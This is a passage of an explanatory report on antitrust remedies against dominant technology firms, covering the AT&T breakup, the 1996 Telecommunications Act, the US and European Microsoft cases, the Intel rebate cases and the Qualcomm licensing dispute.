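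Watzinger and colleagues found that the free licences to Bell's patents under the 1956 decree increased innovation only outside telecommunications. Innovation within telecommunications rose after the breakup, once Bell no longer controlled the main customers. Half of that increase came from firms already patenting in the same subclasses, so a breakup in another industry would probably do less if no competitors were ready to enter.

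### The case against the breakup

#### Equal access without divestiture

AT&T's share of the long-distance market fell only from 100% in 1970 to 92% in 1983, but then from 90% in 1984 to less than 45% in 1997. Datta, in *Divestiture and its implications for innovation and productivity growth in U.S. telecommunications*, credits equal access with helping competitors enter. Before equal access, customers of other carriers usually had to dial a string of extra digits to place a call.

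The economists Robert Crandall and Clifford Winston have argued that better regulation could have produced this competition without a breakup. Nobody can test that directly, because the FCC had not achieved general equal access while AT&T was intact. Their argument is strongest for long distance, where the rule was specific and competitors could report a bad connection. It is weaker for the change in equipment purchases. The decree banned discrimination there too, but a buyer can nearly always find a plausible reason to prefer its own affiliate's switch, and divestiture removed the motive to look for one.

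Lower prices are also weaker evidence for the breakup than they first appear. AT&T's long-distance rates fell by as much as 45% after inflation between 1984 and 1991, and the FCC attributed this to competition. Datta cites other studies that attribute most of the fall to cuts in the access charges that long-distance carriers paid to local companies. The FCC had moved some of those costs onto subscribers' monthly bills, so higher charges for local service offset part of what callers saved on long distance. AT&T's average productivity for 1985–1994 was also lower than in either of the two previous decades.

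#### Bell Labs

The local telephone companies had paid for much of Bell Labs' research through their contracts with AT&T. The breakup ended those contracts and split the laboratory. AT&T kept most of it, while the regional companies jointly owned a new research company, Bellcore. Many people expected basic research to suffer.

After the breakup, AT&T at first raised its research budget, from about $2 billion to $2.7 billion in 1988, and still spent about 10% of Bell Labs' budget on basic research. Work done at the Labs between 1982 and 1990 later earned four Nobel Prizes and three Turing Awards, the highest honour in computer science. Some of that work, including the discovery behind the 1998 physics prize, was done before the breakup took effect.

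Bell Labs declined later, after AT&T separated its equipment business in 1996 as a new company, Lucent, which took most of Bell Labs with it. Lucent shrank drastically after the telecommunications crash of 2000, and in 2008 its successor, Alcatel-Lucent, withdrew from basic physics. The patent study ends in 1990, so it does not cover this decline. The crash and Lucent's mistakes contributed, but the 1984 breakup had removed the guaranteed income that let a telephone company support research with no obvious product. Patent counts are a poor measure of that loss, because much basic research never leads to a patent.

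#### Supervision by a judge

Greene had rejected an injunction because it would need constant supervision, but the bans on the regional companies also required considerable supervision. A company had to ask the court each time it wanted to enter a market covered by the bans. The Justice Department had promised to report every three years on whether the bans were still necessary, as Judge Williams recalled in a 1993 appeal. After the first report, Greene faced motions to lift all the bans. In 1990 Judge Edwards wrote that the appeals court was "again called upon" to review how Greene had interpreted the decree.

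The court lifted the ban on information services in 1991 but kept the bans on manufacturing and long distance. The Department of Justice's *Motion of the United States for a Modification of the Decree* later proposed letting one regional company, Ameritech, sell long-distance service in a limited area on a trial basis once it faced local competition. The department and the court would both supervise the experiment. For more than a decade, one judge decided which businesses some of the country's largest companies could enter. The bans protected competitors but also kept seven well-financed companies out of markets where they might have lowered prices.

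Disputes over interfaces continued under separate ownership. In February 1996 Bell Atlantic, one of the regional companies, joined an equipment maker in suing AT&T for nearly $3.5 billion (Bell Atlantic, 1996). They alleged that AT&T designed its switches to prevent other manufacturers' equipment from connecting to them. A telephone company could now choose its supplier, but once it had installed a switch, it might depend on that supplier for years.

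### The Telecommunications Act of 1996

Congress took over from the court in February 1996. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (1996) ended the decree as of February 8, the day President Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act. Where the decree had kept the local monopolies out of other markets, the Act tried to open the local monopolies themselves. It gave competitors three ways in:

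- They could connect their own networks to the existing local company's network.
- They could lease individual parts of that network, known as network elements, at prices based on cost. An element might be the wire to a customer's home or the use of a switch.
- They could buy the company's retail services at a wholesale discount and resell them.

The regional companies had an incentive to cooperate because they could not sell long-distance service to their local customers in a state until the FCC found that they had met a checklist of duties to competitors there. The FCC granted the first approval in December 1999, for New York.

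The hardest question was how to price leased elements. The FCC told states to estimate what an efficient company would spend to provide each element with current technology, regardless of what the telephone company had spent. Suppose a line to a customer's home costs the telephone company $20 a month, but the state's model puts the efficient cost at $14. A competitor can lease the line for $14 and start selling service immediately, but it then has little reason to build its own, and the telephone company has less reason to improve a network it must share at a loss. At $20, the telephone company recovers its costs, but customers may be paying for decades of inefficiency, and fewer competitors can afford to enter.

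The companies fought over these rules for eight years. In 1999 the Supreme Court told the FCC to reconsider which elements competitors needed, and in 2002 it upheld the pricing method. In 2004 an appeals court struck down important parts of the leasing rules. The FCC then ended the duty to lease switches for serving homes and small businesses. Many competitors had combined these switches with leased lines to offer a complete service without building a network.

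By then competitors served nearly a fifth of the country's telephone lines, far more than before the Act. But many of those lines ran over the old companies' networks, and dozens of new carriers had gone bankrupt when investment dried up after 2000. Leasing let competitors enter quickly, but most of that competition lasted only as long as the leasing rules. Cable and mobile companies, which had their own connections to customers, provided longer-lasting competition.

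The regional companies merged with one another and with the long-distance carriers. One of them, SBC, bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) concludes that "scale won" and that the old AT&T has in key respects reassembled itself. That is true of local and long-distance service, which again have the same owners, but the separation from manufacturing has lasted. AT&T had spun off Lucent partly because the regional companies were reluctant to buy switches from a company about to compete with them, and the merged carriers still buy their network equipment from independent suppliers.

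## United States v. Microsoft, 1994–2011

IBM had left Microsoft free to supply other manufacturers, and by the 1990s nearly all IBM-compatible personal computers ran Microsoft's operating system. The Justice Department sued Microsoft in 1994 and settled for a narrow decree on licensing. It sued again in 1998 and won the leading modern ruling on monopolization, but lost the breakup order on appeal. The case ended with rules on Microsoft's conduct that lasted until 2011.

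### The licensing decree of 1994–95

In its 1994 suit, the government accused Microsoft of protecting its monopoly through its contracts with computer makers and software developers. The main target was the per-processor licence, under which a manufacturer paid Microsoft for every computer it shipped with a given type of processor, even if the machine contained a rival's operating system. If Microsoft charged $30 a machine and a rival charged $20, a manufacturer would pay $50 to install the rival's system and $30 to install Microsoft's. The rival would have had to give its system away to match Microsoft's price.

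Microsoft settled immediately and accepted a ban on per-processor licences. Judge Stanley Sporkin refused to approve the decree because he thought it did too little, but the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in June 1995 that he had exceeded his role under the Tunney Act. Another judge entered the decree that August. Manufacturers could now install another operating system on a computer without also paying Microsoft for that machine, but by then few of their customers wanted one.

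The decree also prohibited Microsoft from making a Windows licence conditional on taking another product, but still let it develop "integrated products". Microsoft then required computer makers to take its web browser, Internet Explorer, with Windows 95. The Justice Department brought contempt proceedings in 1997, and Microsoft replied that the browser and Windows 95 were a single integrated product. The D.C. Circuit accepted this in 1998 but left open whether the bundling broke the Sherman Act, as its later opinion in *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001) recounted. The decree had dealt with the existing dispute over royalties, but its exception for integrated products was broad enough to allow the browser bundling.

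### The applications barrier to entry

An operating system does routine jobs for other programs, such as drawing a box on the screen. Programs call on Windows for these jobs through application programming interfaces (APIs), so programmers do not have to write the code themselves. Windows had thousands of APIs. Other operating systems have different APIs, so a Windows program will not run on them without slow and expensive adaptation, called "porting".

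Suppose porting a program costs $300,000, and a new operating system has 3 million users while Windows has 95 million. A word processor that one user in a hundred will buy for $50 would earn $1.5 million on the new system, so its maker will port it. A program for dentists that one user in a thousand will buy at the same price would earn only $150,000, so its maker will stay with Windows, where it earns $4.75 million. The new system gets the popular programs but lacks thousands of specialised ones. Since few buyers know which programs they will want in three years, most choose Windows to be safe. The new system therefore stays small, and developers of specialised programs still have little reason to port them.

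The trial judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, called this the applications barrier to entry. He found that Windows had more than 95% of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible computers, and more than 80% even with Apple's system included. Windows supported over 70,000 applications. IBM's OS/2 had about 2,500 at its peak, and it was seriously held back by the difficulty of attracting more.

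Microsoft objected that it had also once needed to persuade developers to write for its system. The appeals court answered that Microsoft had not faced an incumbent with as many users and programs as Windows now had. Microsoft could also include its old APIs, which rivals could not freely use in their own systems, in each new version of Windows. The barrier therefore protected Windows even against a better product. CUDA raises a similar barrier for makers of rival AI chips.

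Netscape's Navigator browser and Sun Microsystems' Java offered a way around it. Both were middleware, software that runs on top of an operating system and has its own APIs. A developer who relied only on Java's APIs could sell the same program to users of Windows, OS/2 and Apple's computers with little or no porting. If enough developers did this, buyers could choose an operating system on price and quality. In May 1995 Netscape agreed to include Java with every copy of Navigator, and Navigator soon became the main way Java reached Windows users.

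Neither product could replace Windows at the time. Jackson found that middleware would need several years to become a real substitute. But developers would write for a browser only if many people used it, so Microsoft could end the threat early by keeping Navigator's share down.

### The conduct that the courts condemned

The government and a group of states sued Microsoft on May 18, 1998. Judge Jackson limited each side to 12 main witnesses, took their direct testimony in writing and opened the trial that October. The appeals court issued the final ruling on liability three years after the complaint, whereas the IBM case had taken six years just to reach trial.

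Browser makers had two cheap ways to reach users: computer makers could install the browser at the factory, or internet providers could include it in their sign-up software. Microsoft obstructed both. The appeals court held it liable for its conduct towards:

- **Computer makers.** Windows licences forbade them to remove Microsoft's icons, change the screens that appeared when a customer first started the machine, or promote rival browsers prominently on the desktop. Many makers would not install a second browser beside Internet Explorer, because two icons confused beginners and led to expensive support calls.
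- **Users of Windows 98.** Microsoft took Internet Explorer off the list of programs that users could remove. It also put browser code in the same files as essential Windows code, so deleting one would cripple the other.
- **Internet providers.** Microsoft gave them a place on the Windows desktop if they promoted Internet Explorer exclusively and kept copies of their software with Navigator below a limit, usually 25%. Fourteen of the fifteen largest providers in North America had exclusive deals.
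- **Software developers.** Dozens received early technical information on condition that they made Internet Explorer the default browser in their programs. Microsoft attached similar conditions in favour of its own version of Java.
- **Apple.** Microsoft threatened to cancel the Macintosh version of its Office programs until Apple agreed to make Internet Explorer its default browser.
- **Java programmers and Intel.** Microsoft misled programmers into believing that its Java tools produced software for any system. It also pressed Intel to stop helping Sun, partly by threatening to support a technology from Intel's competitor AMD.

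Other tactics that hurt Netscape and Sun were lawful. Microsoft could give its browser away and pay internet providers for each customer who signed up using that browser. It could also build a version of Java that was incompatible with Sun's, because its version ran Java programs faster.

### The test for exclusionary conduct

To separate these cases, the D.C. Circuit set out a sequence of burdens of proof:

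1. The plaintiff must show that the conduct harmed competition and thereby consumers. Harm to a competitor is not enough.
2. The monopolist may then offer a justification, such as greater efficiency or a more attractive product.
3. The plaintiff must rebut the justification or show that the harm outweighs the benefit.

The monopolist's intent matters only as evidence of the likely effect.

Microsoft lost on the mixed code at the second step because it praised the integration of browser and operating system in general terms but named no benefit from putting their code in the same files. It won on another feature of Windows 98, which sometimes opened Internet Explorer even when the user had chosen a different browser. Microsoft explained that parts of Windows needed functions Navigator lacked, and the plaintiffs did not rebut this.

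The court seldom had to weigh harm against benefit, but it did so for a rule that stopped computer makers from automatically replacing the whole Windows desktop with their own. It held that Microsoft's interest in preventing such a drastic change to its product outweighed the rule's slight effect on competition. The case therefore left the test mostly untried on designs with both large benefits and large harms. The test still gave plaintiffs more room than the IBM equipment cases had, because a real improvement no longer automatically defeated their claims. But the court repeated that judges should be very sceptical of challenges to a dominant firm's product design.

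Under section 1 of the Sherman Act, plaintiffs usually had to show that exclusive contracts closed off roughly 40% or 50% of a market. The court also held that a monopolist's exclusive contracts may violate section 2 even if they close off a smaller share. It did not matter that Netscape could still mail disks to customers or offer downloads, because Microsoft had shut it out of the efficient distribution channels.

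#### What the government lost

The government had also accused Microsoft of trying to monopolize browsers. The appeals court reversed Jackson on this claim and refused to give the plaintiffs another chance to prove it. They had not defined a browser market or shown that barriers to entry would protect a monopoly in it. They had mostly reused their evidence about Windows.

Jackson had also condemned the bundling of browser and Windows under the ordinary tying rule, which makes a tie illegal without a full inquiry into its benefits. The rule's test is whether customers want the two products separately, and the D.C. Circuit thought this was backward-looking. The first carmaker to build in a starter motor would have failed the test because people were still buying starter motors separately. Nearly all operating-system makers, even those with no market power, included a browser, which suggested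 that bundling had real advantages. Developers, for example, could rely on the browser's APIs being present on every machine.

The court therefore sent the tying claim back for case-by-case weighing of benefits and harms, but limited this exception to software that serves as a platform for other companies' programs. The plaintiffs could not use the new hearing to define a browser market they had failed to define earlier. This made the claim hard to prove, and the Justice Department dropped it in September 2001.

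### The causal link and the breakup

Microsoft argued that nobody had proved its conduct had preserved the Windows monopoly. Jackson himself had found too little evidence that Navigator and Java would have brought real competition by then if Microsoft had left them alone. For liability, the appeals court applied a test it called "edentulous", or toothless. The test was met if excluding young rivals was the kind of conduct reasonably capable of helping to maintain a monopoly, and if Navigator and Java were plausible threats when Microsoft acted.

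The same uncertainty counted against a breakup. The court had only inferred the link between Microsoft's acts and its continuing dominance. It told the trial court that, without stronger evidence, divestiture might be inappropriate and an order to stop the unlawful conduct would be enough. In cases about new technology, a monopolist that crushes a rival early can therefore lose on liability and still keep its monopoly, because the early attack leaves no evidence of what the rival would have become.

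Jackson had ordered the breakup in June 2000. One company would have kept Windows, and another would have taken everything else, including Office and Internet Explorer. The plaintiffs argued that an independent owner of Office would have an incentive to sell it for other operating systems, which would lower the applications barrier to entry. Jackson adopted their plan without hearing evidence on it, although Microsoft had offered 23 witnesses. He explained his decision in four paragraphs, saying in part that the government had won and was entitled to some choice of remedy.

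The appeals court vacated the order because Jackson had held no hearing, had not explained how a breakup would restore competition, and had based the order on three violations, only one of which the court upheld. It also removed him from the case for giving secret interviews to reporters during the case, though it found no evidence of actual bias.

The judges also had practical doubts about a breakup. Courts had mostly used divestiture to undo mergers, and Microsoft said it had grown as a single company with one sales force and one research organisation. The court compared Microsoft with United Shoe, which Judge Wyzanski had declined to split for a similar reason. AT&T had been easier to divide because its local companies were already separate subsidiaries. In September 2001 the Justice Department announced it would no longer seek a breakup.

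### The 2002 decree

The department and Microsoft settled that November. Nine states joined the settlement, while nine others and the District of Columbia held out for stronger terms. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, who had replaced Jackson, gave the holdouts much the same remedy. Only Massachusetts appealed, arguing among other things that Microsoft should have to separate the browser code from Windows. In 2004 the appeals court upheld the remedy in an opinion by Chief Judge Ginsburg.

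The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2002) contained four main sets of duties:

- **Freedom for computer makers.** They could install rival middleware, display its icons, offer their own internet sign-up and sell machines that also ran another operating system. Microsoft could not retaliate. It had to offer the largest manufacturers uniform licences at published prices, with volume discounts open to all on objective criteria.
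- **Choice of programs.** Manufacturers and users could hide Microsoft's middleware and make a rival product the default. The code itself could stay in Windows.
- **Interface disclosure.** Microsoft had to publish the APIs that its own middleware used to call on Windows, so that rival browsers and media players could use them too.
- **Protocol licences.** A protocol is a set of rules by which computers exchange messages. Microsoft had to license, on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, the protocols that Windows PCs used to communicate with its servers, the central machines that store files and run programs for a network.

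The decree also banned Microsoft from offering payments or favours in exchange for exclusive promotion of its platform software. Microsoft could withhold details if disclosing them would weaken security or anti-piracy systems.

The protocol licences went beyond the browser dispute. By 2002, a program running on a server could do much of what the government had once expected Navigator to do. If rival servers worked as well with Windows PCs as Microsoft's did, developers could write for those servers, and the choice of PC operating system would matter less.

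The decree created a Technical Committee of three software experts to supervise compliance. None could have worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the previous year unless both sides agreed. The government could inspect Microsoft's source code and interview its staff. This gave the enforcers more technical help than the FCC had when it supervised AT&T. But for most of the important duties, they had to give Microsoft a chance to correct a violation before asking the court for an order.

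### Nine years of protocol documents

In its November 2001 notice, the U.S. Department of Justice promised quick resolution of technical disputes. The protocol licences were due nine months after the parties submitted the decree. Early licensees complained about the prices and terms. Microsoft's archive of the settlement, *U.S. Antitrust Case*, records that the company announced improvements to the licensing programme in April 2003 and again that August.

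Writing the documents was a harder problem. A usable specification has to describe every message, the order the messages arrive in, and what each machine does when something goes wrong. Microsoft's engineers had never needed such a description because they could read the source code. A competitor that relied on an incomplete document might build a server that worked in simple cases but failed in a customer's office.

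By 2006 the documents were still so poor that Microsoft agreed to rewrite them. The court extended the protocol terms by two years from their original expiry in November 2007. According to a status report from the U.S. Department of Justice, the modified decree also kept the Technical Committee in place and named Robert Muglia, a senior vice president, as directly responsible for the rewriting. Putting one manager in charge was a practical response because Microsoft had not made the work a priority.

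The rewrite took longer than planned. The court also extended most of the decree's other terms, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Second Modified Final Judgment* (2009) set out further changes. Redmond Channel Partner's *Decade of Antitrust Scrutiny Ends for Microsoft* (2011) reported that the decree expired on May 12, 2011. By then, a duty that had looked simple had occupied a court, three experts and a large team of Microsoft engineers for more than eight years.

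### The European orders

The European Commission's case began with a 1998 complaint from Sun that Microsoft was withholding information Sun's servers needed to work properly with Windows. In March 2004 the Commission found that Microsoft had abused its dominance by refusing to supply this information and by tying its media player to Windows. It fined Microsoft €497 million for the two abuses.

The European Commission gave Microsoft 120 days to provide complete and accurate interface information to rival server makers. Unlike the American decree, its order also covered the protocols Microsoft's servers used to communicate with each other. A company could therefore add a rival server to a group of Microsoft servers and expect it to share jobs such as checking passwords.

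Microsoft was also late to comply in Europe, where delay cost it more. The Commission fined it €280.5 million in 2006 for incomplete documents and €899 million in 2008 for charging unreasonable prices, though a court later cut the second fine to €860 million. In September 2007 Europe's Court of First Instance upheld the main findings of the 2004 decision. The next month Microsoft agreed to provide the interface information for a single payment of €10,000. Volunteers who wrote Samba, free software that lets other servers work with Windows PCs, obtained the documents that December. In February 2008 Microsoft put some 30,000 pages of protocol documentation online without charge. The price fell soon after the European ruling, but the ruling can't be given all the credit, because American enforcers had been pressing for much of the same material.

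The Commission's media-player order failed. It required Microsoft to offer a version of Windows without the player, which went further than the American rule about hiding icons. But Microsoft could and did charge the same for both versions, so customers had no reason to choose the one without the player. By April 2006 Microsoft had sold fewer than 2,000 copies of it. In 2009 Microsoft settled a later European case by agreeing to show users a menu of competing browsers. The Commission fined it €561 million in 2013 because the menu had been missing from many computers for more than a year.

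### Did the remedy work?

The decree did not end the Windows monopoly on personal computers or save Netscape, which AOL had bought in 1999. Few large computer makers used their new freedom to install a rival browser. Firefox, which descended from Netscape's code, took substantial share from Internet Explorer after 2004, but it spread mainly through downloads. Faster internet connections had made downloading a good way to distribute browsers, and the decree had little to do with that.

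The best statistical evidence concerns business software. *Innovation and profitability following antitrust intervention against a dominant platform* (Thatchenkery and Katila, 2022) studied public US companies that made the programs behind corporate computer systems. Microsoft sold the leading server operating system, with 51% of the market in 2001, and programs that ran on it. It had 16% of the market for database software and 15% for developer tools, but less than 2% in each of three other markets. If the 2001 settlement restrained Microsoft, the effects should have been greater in database software and developer tools, where Microsoft had a larger share.

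Thatchenkery and Katila matched firms in the two markets where Microsoft was stronger with similar firms in the other three, and compared the 66 firms' patenting from three years before the settlement to three years after it. Patenting followed similar paths in the two groups before 2001. Firms in Microsoft's stronger markets averaged 3.4 patents a year in that period, and afterwards they averaged 4.2 more a year than the comparison firms. The increase came from companies with less than 10% of their market, and it was still present ten years later.

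But return on sales, the share of revenue a firm keeps as profit, fell by 9.1 percentage points relative to the comparison group, though the decline faded over the following decade. The extra patents also did not lead to more new products. Thatchenkery and Katila suggest that smaller firms had relied on tools and support that Microsoft stopped providing. One of their examples, Microsoft's version of Java, is awkward because the appeals court had found that Microsoft misled the programmers who used its Java tools. Lower profits could also mean that customers were paying less, but the study did not measure prices.

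The patent result is fairly convincing on timing. Microsoft's own sales grew by only 5.4% in its stronger markets after the settlement, compared with 19.3% in the others. But the affected group contains only two markets, so anything else that affected databases or developer tools after 2001 could produce the same pattern. The number of private firms also fell faster in those two markets, so the settlement did not bring a surge of new companies. The protocol documents were barely usable before 2004, so they cannot explain the early rise in patents. Microsoft's new caution about bundling is a more likely cause.

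Some people credit the same caution with the rise of Google. In the early 2000s, most people reached Google through Internet Explorer, and Microsoft could have steered them to its own search engine or made Google's work badly. One concrete example from the decree itself came in 2007, when Google complained that Windows Vista favoured Microsoft's tool for searching a user's own files, and Microsoft agreed to let users choose another. But file search mattered little to Google, and nobody has shown that Microsoft planned to block Google's web search and held back because of the case.

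The alternative view is that new products weakened Microsoft's dominance without help from the courts. Google's search engine ran on its own servers, and people could use it from any computer with a browser. Smartphones then created a market in which Windows' many programs were of little use. Bill Gates has blamed the antitrust case for distracting Microsoft while Google's Android took the phone market. But he had an obvious interest in that explanation, and Apple's iPhone had also surprised companies with no antitrust troubles.

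The two views are partly compatible. Web programs eventually weakened the applications barrier, much as Netscape had hoped, but about a decade late. Microsoft's conduct probably caused some of that delay. The remedy came too late to undo it, but the case may have stopped Microsoft from using the same methods on the next group of companies while they still needed Windows to reach their users.

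## Intel, Qualcomm and the limits on duties to deal, 1999–2025

Most Windows computers had Intel processors, and in the 1990s Intel took about 80% of worldwide spending on general-purpose microprocessors. The FTC settled with Intel in 1999 and again in 2010. The second settlement protected Nvidia, then a much smaller company, from exclusion by Intel. In the same years, American courts narrowed the circumstances in which a monopolist must deal with its rivals.

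### The 1999 order on technical information

A computer maker needs samples of a new processor, and details such as how much heat it gives off, months before the chip goes on sale. Intel routinely supplied these under confidentiality agreements. The FTC's 1998 complaint accused it of cutting off three customers that had asserted their own patents:

- Digital Equipment, whose Alpha processor outperformed Intel's, had sued Intel over ten patents.
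- Intergraph, which made graphics workstations, had refused Intel a free licence.
- Compaq, Intel's largest customer, had sued another computer maker over technology in parts that Intel supplied.

Some computers stayed on the market for only six months, so even a short delay could ruin a product. Digital and Compaq gave Intel licences, while Intergraph went to court and won an injunction in April 1998.

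Intel settled with the FTC just before trial. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (1999) barred Intel for ten years from withholding chips or advance information because of a patent dispute with a customer. In return, a customer that accused an Intel chip of infringement had to promise not to seek an injunction, though it could still sue for damages. Intel could still withhold either for unrelated reasons, such as a shortage or unpaid bills, and did not have to help anyone design a competing processor.

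Microprocessor Report (1999) called the FTC's order against Intel a "slap on the wrist" that left the rules for dominant technology companies "as muddled as ever". According to the FTC, Chairman Robert Pitofsky thought the staff would have sought the same terms after winning at trial. Commissioner Orson Swindle dissented because he doubted that Intel's treatment of three companies could noticeably slow innovation in such a fast-moving industry. The complaint had inferred that harm without measuring it. But the order was easy to enforce, because customers would know at once if Intel stopped sending them information.

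Three months later a federal appeals court threw out Intergraph's injunction. Intergraph had stopped making processors in 1993, according to the opinion in FindLaw's *Intergraph Corporation v. Intel Corporation*, so it did not compete with Intel in the market Intel dominated. The court held that injuring a customer is not the same as injuring competition. The ruling did not directly contradict the FTC's case, which relied on a different statute and on the threat to rival technology. But no court ever tested the FTC's theory, and Intel had a duty to keep supplying information because it had consented to one.

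### How a loyalty rebate can exclude a rival

The next dispute was about loyalty rebates, which are discounts for customers that buy all or most of what they need from one supplier. Suppose a computer maker needs 100 chips. The dominant supplier charges $100 each but offers 10% off the whole order if the computer maker buys all 100 from it. Its rival can supply only 20.

A loyal customer pays $9,000 for 100 chips. If it buys 20 of them from the rival, it loses the discount and pays the full price of $8,000 for the other 80. To keep the customer's total from rising, the rival can charge at most $1,000 for its 20 chips, or $50 each. If a chip costs either company $60 to make, the dominant supplier earns $30 on each of the 100 chips it sells to a loyal customer, while the rival would lose at least $10 on each of its 20.

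In general, the highest price the rival can charge is

*P* × (1 − *d*/*s*),

where *P* is the list price, *d* is the discount and *s* is the share of the customer's needs that the rival can supply. Economists call *s* the contestable share. With a list price of $100 and a 10% discount, the results are:

| Chips the rival can supply | Highest price it can charge |
|---|---|
| 20 | $50 |
| 30 | $67 |
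| 50 | $80 |
| 100 | $90 |

At a cost of $60, the rebate excludes a rival that can supply 20 chips but not one that can supply 30. A court therefore needs a good estimate of the contestable share, which depends on the rival's factories, its range of models and the customer's willingness to switch. The rebate also lowers prices for loyal customers, so banning it could raise what they pay. The OECD lists conditional rebates among the practices authorities should watch for in AI hardware.

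### AMD's settlement and the FTC's 2010 order

AMD, Intel's only significant competitor in PC processors, sued in June 2005 over Intel's rebates and other sales practices. They settled in November 2009. Under the agreement in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2009), Intel paid AMD $1.25 billion and promised for ten years not to reward customers for buying only Intel chips or for delaying AMD products. The promises would lapse early if Intel's share of PC processors stayed below 65% for a year. The companies did not agree about retroactive discounts, which apply to every chip once a customer reaches a target, and AMD remained free to ask governments to ban them.

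The FTC sued Intel a month later, partly over graphics processors (GPUs). The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2010) explains that Nvidia was developing GPUs for general computing, which threatened to reduce the need for Intel's processors. Nvidia also made chipsets, the chips that connect a processor to the rest of the computer. Intel allegedly misled Nvidia about its plans, so Nvidia wasted time designing chipsets that Intel never intended to let work with its next processors. Intel's alleged motive was to protect its processor monopoly, much as Microsoft had attacked Netscape to protect Windows.

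Intel again settled. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of October 2010 contained these terms:

- **PCI Express.** Graphics cards exchange data with the processor through this industry-standard connection. Intel had to include it in its mainstream PC and server platforms for six years and could not deliberately slow it for GPUs in a way that broke the standard. Intel could choose which version of the standard to use.
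- **Notice to Nvidia.** Once a year for four years, Intel had to tell Nvidia which version each planned processor would support and when it would go on sale.
- **Design changes.** Intel could not change a product in a way that made a competitor's processor or GPU perform worse, unless the change brought a real benefit to Intel's own product. Intel had to prove the benefit.
- **Discounts.** Intel could not reward customers for exclusivity or for the share of their purchases it received. It could discount the chips a customer bought beyond a threshold, but not all of them.
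- **Shortages.** Intel could decide which large customers got scarce chips, but could not use these decisions to punish anyone for buying from a competitor.
- **Outside factories.** Intel had to offer changes to its patent agreements with AMD, Nvidia and Via, a small Taiwanese processor maker, so that they could show outside manufacturers that their products were licensed.

In the example, the discount rule would have let the rival charge $90 per chip instead of $50. If the dominant supplier can discount only the chips after the 80th, a customer that buys 20 from the rival loses the $10 discount on only those 20.

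The design rule was easier to apply than the test in the Microsoft case because it didn't require weighing harm against benefit. But a small benefit could therefore excuse a change that did great harm. The FTC kept the right to challenge such changes under ordinary antitrust law. It could also appoint technical consultants at Intel's expense, up to a total of $2 million.

The FTC obtained the order less than eleven months after suing, though its complaint described conduct going back ten years. FTC chairman Jon Leibowitz told reporters that six years of PCI Express support would cover two generations of GPUs, according to The Register's *FTC settles Intel lawsuit to 'help consumers'* (2010).

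Nobody has measured the effect of the PCI Express term. Intel might well have kept the connection anyway, because it was already standard and many other devices needed it. But Intel had designed at least one chip without it, for small laptops, and the FTC (2010) had to amend the order so that Intel could ship that chip until June 2013. Training neural networks on Nvidia's cards became widespread while the term was in force, and many of those cards were in machines with Intel processors.

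The order did not bring back Nvidia's chipset business. Nvidia gave that up and settled its licensing dispute with Intel in January 2011 for $1.5 billion. The order made it easier for AMD to use outside factories and reach customers, but AMD's share of processor sales recovered only after 2017, when it introduced better designs and Intel fell behind in manufacturing.

### The European fine

The European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in May 2009 for giving loyalty rebates and for paying computer makers to hold back AMD products. It treated the rebates as illegal by their nature, but also used the as-efficient-competitor test to assess whether a company with Intel's costs could have matched them without losing money.

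The General Court, the EU's lower court, upheld the fine in 2014 without reviewing how the Commission had applied the test. In 2017 the Court of Justice told the lower court to consider Intel's objections. The General Court found errors in the Commission's calculations and annulled the whole fine in January 2022. Slaughter and May's *General Court annuls European Commission's 2009 €1.06 billion fine on Intel* adds that the Commission had not properly considered how long the rebates lasted, how much of the market they covered or whether Intel had a strategy to exclude competitors.

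The annulment became final on 24 October 2024 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment by the General Court*, 2024). The Commission had failed to prove that the rebates could exclude an equally efficient rival, but the courts did not find the rebates harmless. In the example, too, a modest error in the contestable share would be enough to change the result.

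The courts had left in place the findings on what they called "naked restrictions". Paul, Weiss' *EU Court Reduces Intel's Fine for Naked Restrictions in CPU Market* describes these as obligations on HP, Acer and Lenovo to delay, limit or stop selling computers with AMD processors. The Commission did not need to calculate a contestable share to condemn them, because a payment to keep a rival's product off the market is not a price cut. In September 2023, the Commission imposed a new fine of €376 million.

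According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Microprocessors market* (2025), the General Court reduced the fine to €237 million in December 2025 because the restrictions had affected relatively few computers and some of the restrictions were a year apart. The proceedings had lasted more than 25 years, according to Macfarlanes' *Intel saga may finally be at an end*. By then, it was too late for a fine to affect the computers that HP, Acer and Lenovo had held back in the 2000s.

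### Qualcomm's "no license, no chips" policy

Qualcomm sells modem chips, which connect phones to cellular networks. It also owns patents on technology that any phone must use to follow certain network standards, and it had promised to license these patents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Under its "no license, no chips" policy, it sold modems only to phone makers that had taken a patent licence. They paid Qualcomm a royalty on every phone, even one with another company's modem. Qualcomm refused to license rival modem makers.

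The FTC sued Qualcomm in January 2017, arguing that phone makers accepted excessive royalties because they could not risk losing its modems. Suppose a fair royalty is $5 and every company's modem sells for $20, so a phone maker pays $25 in total. Qualcomm threatens to cut off supply and raises the royalty to $12. It can then cut its modem price to $13 and still collect $25. A rival must also charge $13 to match that total, but it gets no part of the royalty.

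Judge Lucy Koh, of the federal court in northern California, held a trial in January 2019 and ruled for the FTC that May. She ordered Qualcomm to license rival modem makers, stop making exclusive supply deals, and negotiate royalties without threatening to cut off chips. The FTC would monitor its compliance for seven years. The Justice Department sided with Qualcomm against the FTC, and the Defense Department warned that the order could harm national security, as it had when the government tried to break up the Bell System. An appeals court suspended the main terms in August 2019, so they were never properly tested.

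The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed the ruling in August 2020. It held that Qualcomm had no antitrust duty to license its competitors, and the FTC no longer defended that part of Koh's reasoning. The court said contract and patent law could address any breach of Qualcomm's licensing promises. High royalties hurt phone makers, but they were Qualcomm's customers and did not compete in the modem market. The court also thought the royalty was neutral because phone makers paid the same amount whichever modem they used, and it saw no proof that Qualcomm sold chips below cost.

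Critics reply that a charge on every phone is not neutral when one of the competitors collects it. They have a point, since in the example the rival loses $7 a chip and Qualcomm loses nothing. But Qualcomm also earns the $12 royalty when a rival makes the sale, so it has less reason to cut its modem price than the example suggests. The size of any overcharge was also disputed.

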